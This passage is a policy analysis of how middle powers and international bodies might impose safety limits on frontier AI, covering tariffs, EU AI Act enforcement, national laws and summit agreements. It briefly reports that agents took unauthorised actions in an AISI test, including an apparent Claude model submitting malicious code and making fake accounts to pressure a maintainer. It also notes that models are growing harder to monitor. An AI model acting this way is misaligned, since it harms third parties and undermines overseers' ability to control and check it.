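Washington can also try to split the bloc by exempting any country that drops the rule from its tariffs. Suppose the bloc has ten equal members, each worth $2 billion in profit to the developer. The threat would still work if seven left, because the remaining three markets would be worth $6 billion. But if the tariffs cost each member $1.5 billion, every member has a reason to leave, since it would save that money and might still get a safer model if the others held out. Once eight have left, only $4 billion of profit is at stake and the developer refuses. The members could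 prevent this by agreeing to compensate whichever country Washington targets, or by penalising those that leave.

In the example, the bloc's influence depends most on having a choice of suppliers, so it helps the bloc if many companies can build good models. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report that Amazon and Microsoft supported, argues that competition could spread power over AI among more firms. The bloc would lose this advantage if the leading developers jointly refused to comply, or if the US government forbade them to.

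### American retaliation so far

The Trump administration has repeatedly threatened Europe over its technology rules. The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026) reports that in February Macron said the United States would certainly attack those rules within months. David Sacks had argued that Europe's fines on American companies worked like a tariff and might affect American tariffs.

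On 23 July the EU fined Google €890 million, about $1 billion, for favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers. Trump said the next day that he would open an investigation under Section 301, an American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. He predicted that the EU would have to reverse the penalties and accused it of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* notes that a new investigation would take months and that the two sides had agreed in 2025 to cap most American tariffs on EU goods at 15 percent.

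Trump seems to have been slow to act on the threat. On 28 November, a campaigner writing in Townhall was still urging him to formally open the investigation (*Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans*, 2026). The administration proposed new tariffs that month, but over industrial overcapacity rather than technology rules. The European Commission replied that total tariffs must stay within the 15 percent cap.

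In June, Trump also threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from individual EU members that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. When European leaders discussed an EU-wide tax in November, France, Italy, Spain and Denmark supported it, while Ireland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Malta were reluctant. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* quotes no leader who blames American threats for the split, and Ireland's prime minister cited competitiveness. Still, the split shows how easily a bloc can divide when some members have more to lose than others.

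A safety limit on AI would be less exposed to this kind of division. A new EU tax needs every member's consent, but the AI Act is already law, and the Commission can enforce it against a developer without a unanimous vote, so Ireland could not veto a fine. The Commission might still hesitate for fear of tariffs on the whole EU. These disputes were about fines and taxes, not AI safety rules, so they only suggest how Washington would respond to a recall of Claude or ChatGPT.

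### Can a company comply in Europe alone?

Even a successful threat may protect only people in the bloc. Suppose a developer can meet a condition either by changing its model everywhere for $5 billion or by making a separate European version for $2 billion. It will make the separate version. If the separate version would cost $8 billion instead, the developer will change the model everywhere, and users in Nigeria will benefit from a law they had no part in making. The second outcome is an example of the Brussels Effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because firms find one global standard cheaper than several.

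Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought that large American companies whose systems the AI Act would class as high-risk were particularly likely to apply EU rules worldwide. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, is more doubtful. In Schwab and colleagues' summary of his argument, he compares the Act with the GDPR, the EU's 2018 privacy law. Companies rebuilt their systems for collecting and storing personal data to obey the GDPR, and then had nothing to gain from keeping a weaker system for other countries. By contrast, he argues, an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with building the model.

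M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program reaches the opposite conclusion about the EU's code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Iradukunda argues that the code's safety measures all apply to the model itself, not to the products built on it. Because customising a model for each market would be so expensive, Iradukunda expects signatories to follow the code everywhere.

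Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models, the same models Iradukunda writes about, because the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself. He thinks such requirements could shape global practice if the EU specifies them early enough. Their remaining disagreement is about how much of the code requires a developer to change the model.

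Whether European rules change what an AI company does elsewhere depends on the measure. A company can send a risk assessment or an incident report to EU regulators alone. Guarding a model's weights against theft protects every country, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests affects everyone who uses that version. But many safeguards are separate programs that check questions and answers, and a company could run a stricter one for European accounts only. It can also release a model later in Europe, or not at all, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models. Iradukunda is therefore probably right about security and training, but less so about safeguards that a company can switch on by location.

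Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that the EU's influence comes more from making one set of evidence cheap to prepare and easy to reuse than from its bans. If every report on a model stated which version the evaluators tested, what access they had and which methods they used, regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could decide whether the test met their own standards without repeating it. Without a common format, he warns, a company might prepare five different packages of evidence. He expects a common format to appeal most to countries that import AI, since those with AI industries may prefer their own system even if it costs more.

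Foreign legislatures have mostly not copied the EU's AI law. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the exception and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, contrasts two roles for the EU's law: a global standard, or one approach among several in which countries learn from each other. The second is a more modest aim, but it would still suit a middle power that wants usable test results more than a copy of European law.

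### Leicht's case against outside pressure

Anton Leicht argued in January 2026 that AI safety advocates should stop trying to use middle powers to change how American and Chinese companies build AI.

Leicht argues that outside pressure doesn't work. The AI Act is unpopular, the EU has delayed its enforcement several times, and its rules reflect what people thought about AI in 2023. He concedes that these weaknesses apply least to the safety chapter of the code of practice, which he calls effective. But he expects a developer to enlist the US government as soon as any part of the chapter becomes a real burden, and he doubts that the code's transparency adds enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort. He is even more dismissive of a campaign for red lines at the United Nations, and suspects that most people with power over AI have never heard of it.

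Leicht also explains why the GDPR is a misleading precedent. Rules that reach abroad work best when mid-level officials can agree on them quietly and companies build their systems around them before politicians notice. Each new attempt meets resistance sooner. AI is now a major political issue in every capital, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules on American technology companies. He doesn't think a Democratic president would welcome European control either.

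Leicht then argues that trying to constrain the United States from outside does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", and campaigners who announce this aim make treaties harder to negotiate. Campaigners can also lose influence at home. A government that uses its scarce bargaining power to make AI safer for the whole world has less left for its own economy, and Leicht says advocates have hesitated to support European data centres for fear of creating another competitor in the AI race.

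He argues that safety groups should instead use their limited money, staff and credibility to help middle powers cope with AI. Criminals may attack these countries early because their people are rich and their governments less prepared. These countries can't regulate the models at the source, so their governments would have to pay for defences, and Europe's rearmament budgets would be a natural source of money. He also wants advocates to help prevent mass unemployment in countries that can't tax the AI companies, and to reduce the risk that a sudden loss of position leads to war. He adds that if this work made middle powers stronger, they might one day be able to influence AI development.

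The argument about wasted effort is hard to dismiss, because better defences against hackers help a country whatever the US government does, while nobody benefits from a failed campaign to change a model. Leicht's evidence that the campaigns cause a backlash is weaker, because it rests mostly on his reading of the political mood. Following his advice would also be a smaller change for governments than for campaigners. Schwab and colleagues found that the middle powers they studied already aim most of their rules at how people use AI, in areas such as public administration, online platforms and finance.

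Defence is limited, however, because the best tools for finding software flaws are now frontier models. A country that wants to protect its hospitals needs access to them, which Washington or a developer can refuse. Leicht accepts this in Asterisk, where he advises middle powers to bargain for access. He therefore agrees that they have something to bargain with, but disagrees about what they should ask for.

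### Support in return for access

The Forethought essay turns that request into a plan. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the United States could then dominate the world economy. Its proposal for Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan relies on Washington's need for their chips and political support to stay ahead of China.

In the first stage, these countries would support the United States and insist on access to frontier models in return. Their companies would pay the same prices as American ones, and their armed forces would get comparable access. They would host data centres, invest in AI companies and use the models so widely that developers would lose a lot of money if they cut these countries off. They would also build up their factories and robotics, because turning AI's ideas into goods requires physical industry. Brookings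 likewise sees industrial AI as the most realistic opportunity for middle powers.

If the United States refused access, middle powers would threaten to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China. The essay acknowledges that this is far outside normal politics. Later they might demand "kill switches", arrangements that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington cut them off.

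The second stage is a safeguard in case the first one fails. Middle powers would demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries. America could become as rich as it liked but could not use the system to attack its allies or interfere in their government. This would be binding only if nobody in the United States could retrain or replace the system, so Americans would have to give up some military and political control to AI permanently. The essay calls this potentially "insane" from the American point of view and says it would be very hard to verify. Middle powers also become weaker as the United States pulls ahead, so they would have to start making demands now, for instance to see the rules that American government models follow.

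The plan uses middle powers' leverage well, but its main aim is to avoid domination. Forethought suggests that stronger middle powers could press for a pause, though it says the United States might refuse. It also lists a faster race and more wars among the possible drawbacks. The threat to supply China is the most worrying part for anyone who wants safety limits. If the threat failed and the allies carried it out, China would catch up faster and both superpowers would have another reason to hurry. Many of these countries also mistrust Beijing, as Capri notes, so Washington may not believe the threat.

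### A coalition to stop superintelligence

In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, the London AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI propose that middle powers use economic pressure to stop the development of superintelligence. They argue that a country outside the race can now only ally itself with a superpower and hope to keep its independence after that superpower wins. They call this the "Vassal's Wager". They add that even a loyal ally would have almost no influence over whether the winner's AI escaped human control.

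Members of the agreement would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside it and limit imports of AI services from them. They would also have to accept checks on their own AI development, modelled on the treaty by Scher and colleagues. If an outside country pursued more dangerous research, all members would respond together with penalties fixed in advance, rising from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

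The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Until then, no country would have to confront a superpower or bear the agreement's burdens. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over a fifth of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people, so these richer middle powers would need India, or several other large countries, to join before the agreement could take effect.

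The plan then relies on growing membership. Each new member makes staying outside more costly, until one superpower joins to isolate the other and the last holdout has to follow. The proposal acknowledges that the main danger is delay. If a superpower came to believe that superintelligence was close and would bring total victory, it might accept any economic loss to build it.

Leicht praises this proposal's candour and thinks it shows how much pressure would be necessary. He also considers it impossible, because it gives members no way to retreat and large rewards for defecting. The bargaining example supports his point about defection. Washington could offer Japan continued military protection or exempt Germany from tariffs, and either offer would be worth more to the country receiving it than its small share in keeping the coalition together. Joint penalties spread the harm from retaliation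 only if the members also agree to compensate whoever suffers most.

The claim to self-defence is no more credible than the military strikes in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and it would probably deter many governments from joining. The trade measures don't depend on it and would be more credible without it. ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), also appeals to the superpowers' own interests, arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If the American and Chinese governments believed this, they would have their own reason to agree.

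### How far 2026 has changed the arguments

Leicht's claim that foreign technology rules can no longer go unnoticed in Washington looks stronger than when he made it, because Trump responded to the Google fine within a day. Leicht's other claim, that the US government will protect developers from any burdensome rule, has not yet been tested on AI safety rules. The slow follow-up in July's dispute also gives the EU some reason to doubt that every threat will lead to a tariff.

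Some of the push for AI safety rules now comes from within American AI companies, which makes it less plausible to dismiss the rules as a foreign import. Since January, employees of the leading American developers have asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, and Amodei has asked for a binding law. A European official who demands independent testing can now quote the head of an American developer. American opponents still have other objections to such rules.

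Recent events give middle powers less reason to expect that supporting the United States will secure access. The June export order cut off partner countries soon after Anthropic had let them use Mythos. In Asterisk, Leicht also describes an executive order that gives the US government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed in June shows that access is still negotiable, but a promise of access offers little security if Washington can withdraw it without warning. This supports Forethought's view that middle powers need a way to punish a broken promise. Giving up chips, sites or money before they have one is therefore riskier.

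The Conjecture and ControlAI plan depends on economic pressure starting before the superpowers think superintelligence is within reach, and delay has already hurt its chances. Amodei says AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer. Meanwhile, European governments could not agree on a tax on digital companies, a much smaller step than an embargo on their largest trading partner.

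Requiring information or testing is more realistic than demanding a halt. It burdens developers less and gives Washington less reason to retaliate. It also would have been useful several times in 2026, when companies reported incidents months late. A middle power can make this request now, using access to its existing market as leverage.

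## What middle powers have put into law

Middle powers have written many rules about AI, but very few bind the companies that build frontier models. The fullest evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who read the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions and recorded what each rule requires, who must obey it and whether it has legal force. Their paper is a working draft from August 2026, and its data end on 30 July, three days before the EU could enforce its rules on developers.

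### Twenty jurisdictions and four kinds of rule

The sample consists of the EU, France, Germany, Britain, Switzerland, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Schwab and colleagues chose them for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read. They also scored them on economic weight, computing resources, diplomacy and similar measures to check that the sample covered a wide range. The percentages describe only these twenty, not middle powers in general, because the sample isn't random.

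The researchers looked for four kinds of rule:

- duties to assess risks serious enough to disrupt a whole sector or cause grave harm
- duties to test a model or check claims about it
- bans on particular uses or capabilities, along with any monitoring for breaches
- duties to report serious incidents

They left out defence and national security, where governments often keep the rules secret.

In most surveys of AI law, a blank can mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked for one. Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" only after searching the official sources and sending their findings to an outside expert, who did not point to anything they had missed. They recorded 205 of these absences. South Africa has one in each of the four areas, because the only document that might have counted, a national AI policy, never got past the draft stage. Anthropic's AI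 model Claude Opus helped extract about 80 percent of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

### Many rules, few of them binding

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have rules in at least three of the four areas, according to the paper's abstract, though the figure in its conclusion is fifteen. Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 percent) are binding. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. France and Germany are among the ten because their binding rules come from the EU.

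The gap is clearest in testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing and checking, but only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's Framework Act. The researchers write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, which contradicts their count for Korea. Ninety of the 136 provisions let an organisation assess itself, and most name a type of test without specifying what result counts as a failure.

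Laws on incident reporting are even less developed. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. The other ten have 27 provisions between them, but only three of these set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two of the three are European, and the third covers Brazil's courts. No jurisdiction has made anyone responsible for combining reports from different developers, so a fault that caused a little damage in each of five models might never be noticed.

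The researchers counted 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful result. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. None of the 127 sets a measured level of capability at which it takes effect. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to hack.

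This pattern exists because a country that already punishes people for making sexual images of children can extend the offence to AI-generated images with a short amendment, while no country has an older law against AI systems that are too capable at finding software flaws. Campaigners who want international red lines on capabilities will therefore find few national laws to build on. The strictest bans are also often the hardest to enforce, since 27 of the 39 absolute bans don't specify how to detect a breach.

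The count of binding rules may understate what governments can achieve. None of Japan's 25 provisions is binding, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". A bank in the Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. Such pressure works on companies that depend on the regulator, but it probably works less well on a developer in San Francisco that has no such licence.

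The method also favours the EU because the researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act. And because they counted sections of text, a long, cautious guide can produce more provisions than a short, strict law. Neither problem affects the main finding much, since different categories would probably not reveal many binding duties on developers that this search missed.

### What the EU requires of developers

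The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 every such company has had to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission defines as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

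The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can update the criteria as the technology changes, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

The developer of a systemic-risk model has four further duties under Article 55, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The article gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

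A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail, and its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, while X signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta still has to obey the Act but must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

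The code leaves developers a good deal of discretion. For example, it defines a near miss, but developers have to report one to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, only if they conclude that it seriously undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. This looks too generous after a year in which several companies reported incidents months late.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which the Act regulates because of what people use them for. Most of these systems now have until December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those built into regulated products have until August 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models, so Leicht's complaint that the EU keeps delaying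 its AI law is mostly about the high-risk rules. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice legal force throughout the EU, so the safety chapter still applies only to companies that sign it.

The same amendments gave the AI Office sole oversight of products that a developer builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A single office can now examine both a developer's model and the chatbot the developer builds on it.

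The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*), and can fine a developer that fails to comply (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

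| Decision | What the developer still decides | What the EU can do |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | The level it works to before launch | Demand safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Which threshold represents that risk | The capability thresholds in its own framework | Decide which models carry the extra duties |
| Whether the model crosses it | The result of its own tests | Run or commission a separate evaluation |
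| Whether to order a halt | Whether to train the model, and whether to sell it outside the EU | Restrict or recall it within the EU |
| How to punish a breach | Nothing | Impose fines |

Under the Act, the developer has no say in punishment. The Commission makes the final decision on whether a model can be sold in Europe, and it has a right to check the developer's tests. But a developer doesn't need permission to launch. It assesses its own model first, and the Commission normally has to find a problem after the launch before it can step in.

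The Act is weakest before a model reaches the market, because it exempts research, testing and development at that stage unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. The Hugging Face break-in is a hard case because it began in a test and one of the two models was unreleased. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers the unreleased model. The Commission could reply that a test that ended in another company's database took place in real-world conditions, whatever OpenAI intended, and that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. How this is resolved will determine how much the Act can do about the kind of accident that worried people most in 2026.

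### The first four months of enforcement

Until August the Commission depended on companies' goodwill to see their models. OpenAI offered it access to a new model in the spring, but the Commission was still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a spokesman told reporters that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its new powers began.

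The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after those powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on the 26th. One set of requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after launch. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

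In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission has acted quickly, but so far it has only asked questions. Uuk describes an open letter, supported by Stuart Russell among others, that calls for the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also includes the criticism that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

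That capacity is still small. The AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026), or about one for each company that received the August requests. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI alone. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, but they are not full-time inspectors. With so few staff, the Office would do better to examine a handful of frontier developers closely than to send questionnaires to everyone.

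Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an earlier appeal for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Four months have passed without a penalty. This is not yet a sign of weakness, since a fair investigation takes time and a court might overturn a rushed fine, but it means nobody knows whether the Commission would take Claude or ChatGPT off the European market.

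### South Korea, Brazil and Kenya

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the sample with its own binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Its 2025 Framework Act and a 2026 decree require companies that develop or provide AI to assess and manage risks. For a model to be covered, it must reach the decree's training threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, be state of the art and pass a test of severity. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

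The Korean act has two gaps. Schwab and colleagues found that it mentions dangers to infrastructure, public health, rights and financial stability, but no catastrophic risk such as help with biological weapons. It also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. In voluntary guidelines, the country's financial supervisor asks financial companies to report at once if an AI incident might spread through the financial system, even if it hasn't happened yet. The guidelines cover near misses better than the EU's code does, but only in finance. Another rule, for the largest models, was out for consultation in the summer and may fill part of the gap.

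Brazil has 18 binding provisions, more than any jurisdiction except the EU, but its rules on risk assessment, testing and incident reporting don't bind model developers. Two bodies made rules for areas they already controlled. The electoral court regulates people who distribute AI-generated campaign material. The National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, requires audits of the impact assessments for AI used by judges, and reports of harmful incidents within 72 hours. A general AI bill that would apply to developers has been before the legislature for more than three years.

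Kenya has no binding rules of this kind. Under a February 2026 bill, AI providers would have to assess risks, a regulator would accredit independent auditors, and a new AI commissioner would have enforcement powers. If the bill passed, Kenya's written law would be stricter than Japan's or Canada's. Because Kenya's market is small, the less expensive duties, such as incident reports, would still be the easiest to enforce.

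Schwab and colleagues noticed that some of the most demanding bills come from countries with small AI industries, while countries with larger industries tend to prefer voluntary rules. They do not settle on a reason. Governments may find it easier to be strict when they have few local companies to upset, but drafting a bill is also much easier than passing one. Businesses, academics and civil society opposed Chile's bill, which is modelled closely on the EU's law, at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

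### What Britain gains from testing

Britain has taken almost the opposite approach to Kenya, with a strong testing body and no general AI bill. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards. It also compares what people can do using a model to what they could do already, a method that Schwab and colleagues found elsewhere only in the EU's code. But the institute has no statutory powers, so it tests the models that companies choose to submit and can't make a developer change or withhold one.

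The main benefit is that governments get information that doesn't come from the developer. In December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. The Commission had been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the same trend weeks earlier. A government with its own evidence can judge whether the companies' answers are complete.

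Testing can also reveal dangers that testers weren't looking for. In July the institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. In one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Developers have less incentive than the institute to run such experiments on their own products and publish the results.

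In the same episode, the institute, a public body, made much the same kind of mistake as OpenAI by leaving the model with internet access and without its safeguards against hacking. A law that gives state inspectors access to dangerous models should hold those inspectors to the same containment rules as the companies.

The institute's lack of power matters most when a repair takes a long time. Suppose the institute finds a way around a model's safeguards on weapons questions. The developer will probably fix the flaw if that takes a week, since the institute has done useful work for free. But if the fix takes three months and a rival is about to launch, the developer can release the model anyway. The institute could then warn the public, but a detailed warning might help attackers.

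Giving the institute the power to block a release would solve that problem, but some companies might then stop sharing unreleased models. They may share them now because the results can't be used against them. The EU can fine a developer that refuses access. Britain could do the same, but the threat would be weaker because its market is smaller. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the early tests voluntary and bar public bodies from buying any frontier model the institute hasn't tested.

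### How ready middle powers are to set limits

No jurisdiction in the sample bans the sale of models that exceed a set level of measured ability. The EU comes closest, since it can remove a model from its market before the model causes a disaster, but it has not yet used that power. Laws and bills elsewhere contain little about where the limit should be. This record doesn't support the claim that middle powers as a group are ready to set limits on frontier models.

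American law sets no such level either, so it would be unfair to blame middle powers alone. The EU already has a clearer legal power to stop sales of a frontier model within its territory than any American state does. A country without AI laws may still be able to pass them. Switzerland has written almost nothing, possibly because it expects to benefit from the EU's rules without joining.

The record better supports a smaller claim, that several middle powers could soon require outside testing. Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Each of the others could give its body that power through domestic law, without waiting for a treaty or an agreement on red lines. Japan already requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to undergo checks before release and after major model updates. Extending this requirement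 to AI sold to hospitals and banks would be a modest step, and developers that wanted those customers would have to accept the checks.

Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or some part of it. Fifteen of them describe the technology or its output, while the EU and Korea also use computing thresholds, which differ by a factor of ten. Governments can share incident reports despite these differences, but joint limits would be harder because governments would first have to agree on which dangerous models to ban.

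## International agreements and institutions for AI limits

Governments need to agree on which models are too dangerous to sell if a limit is to hold across borders. They also need a way to verify compliance, a body that brings them together when somebody crosses that threshold, and a consequence for crossing it.

OpenAI's Astra shows why an agreed limit also needs verification, a body to convene governments, and a consequence for breaking it. Suppose governments had agreed that no company may release a model with critical hacking abilities until outside testers approve its safeguards. Without verification, they would have learned that Astra had crossed the threshold only because OpenAI announced it. Without a convening body, each government would have had to work out a response alone, with little time to do it, since customers were using Astra heavily within ten days of the announcement.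 And if breaking the agreement had no consequence, OpenAI could have launched Astra despite any objections.

Better verification lets governments deter violations with smaller penalties, which they are more likely to impose. In a hypothetical case where a company would gain $5 billion by breaking a limit and inspectors catch one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed $50 billion to deter it. If inspectors catch half of violations, the penalty only has to exceed $10 billion.

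### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no safety threshold, but the governments commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio oversees.

Six months later in Seoul, ministers signed a statement promising to work out thresholds for severe risk, but they haven't done so. China did not sign the statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, Britain partly because it thought the text contained too little about national security. In New Delhi a year later, the hosts concentrated on spreading AI's benefits.

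The summits have made more progress on verification than on setting thresholds. They led to a network of government testing bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members have tested models together and compared their methods. But the network can't demand access to a model, and it has no agreed threshold to test against.

The summits are too slow a way to convene governments. The gaps between them have grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, and the next summit will come sixteen months after New Delhi. If governments had waited for the next summit to discuss Astra, they would have met nine months after OpenAI's announcement.

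### A convention, a deadline and a scientific panel

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed that month, though a signature without ratification doesn't commit it to much. Countries that join must make sure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban uses that are not.

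The convention has legal force, which the summit declarations lack, but it barely addresses limits on frontier AI. It sets no capability threshold, so a country could follow every article while a company on its territory trained a model of any ability. It exempts national defence, lets members exclude national security, and mostly excludes research and development before a system is in use. Members report on their own compliance to a conference of all members, which can discuss a bad report but cannot impose penalties.

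In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. They warned that engineered pandemics and mass unemployment could follow if AI far surpassed human abilities. They urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but left the choice of lines to them.

By early December 2026 governments had no such agreement. The deadline was probably always too short for a treaty, but it gave diplomats and campaigners something to measure progress against. Leaving the choice of lines open made the text easy to sign but hard to negotiate from, because two governments could both support "red lines" and mean different ones.

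The United Nations has concentrated on shared evidence. According to a UN timeline, the mandate for its work on AI governance comes from two 2024 agreements, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly then set up a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 scientists in February 2026 over American objections, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July. The panel warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that the panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September.

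The panel may help governments agree on a threshold by giving them shared evidence, but it has no power to verify anything. UN Secretary-General António Guterres could only encourage experts at the frontier companies to engage with it. Its mandate excludes military AI and bars it from prescribing policy. The Geneva dialogue is open to every UN member, including the countries that the summits and the G7 tend to leave out, but governments discuss AI there rather than negotiate rules.

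### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The most specific request from governments came on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Støre had explained the motive a few days earlier, arguing that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

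The leaders made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
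- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The last demand covers three of the four requirements in one sentence. No earlier statement by so many heads of government had come as close to describing a working international limit. The demand lacks the fourth requirement, a consequence, because the leaders did not say what should happen after the states had met.

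Some of the other wording is less firm than it looks. The Jakarta Post reported that the leaders had urged "binding" safety measures, but the leaders addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies, not legislatures. A company can make a test mandatory under its own policy and then change the policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) more accurately notes that the call creates no agency or compulsory testing and specifies no thresholds. The leaders also did not define a "qualified" evaluator or say how much access is enough, which is what OpenAI and its outside testers spent the autumn negotiating.

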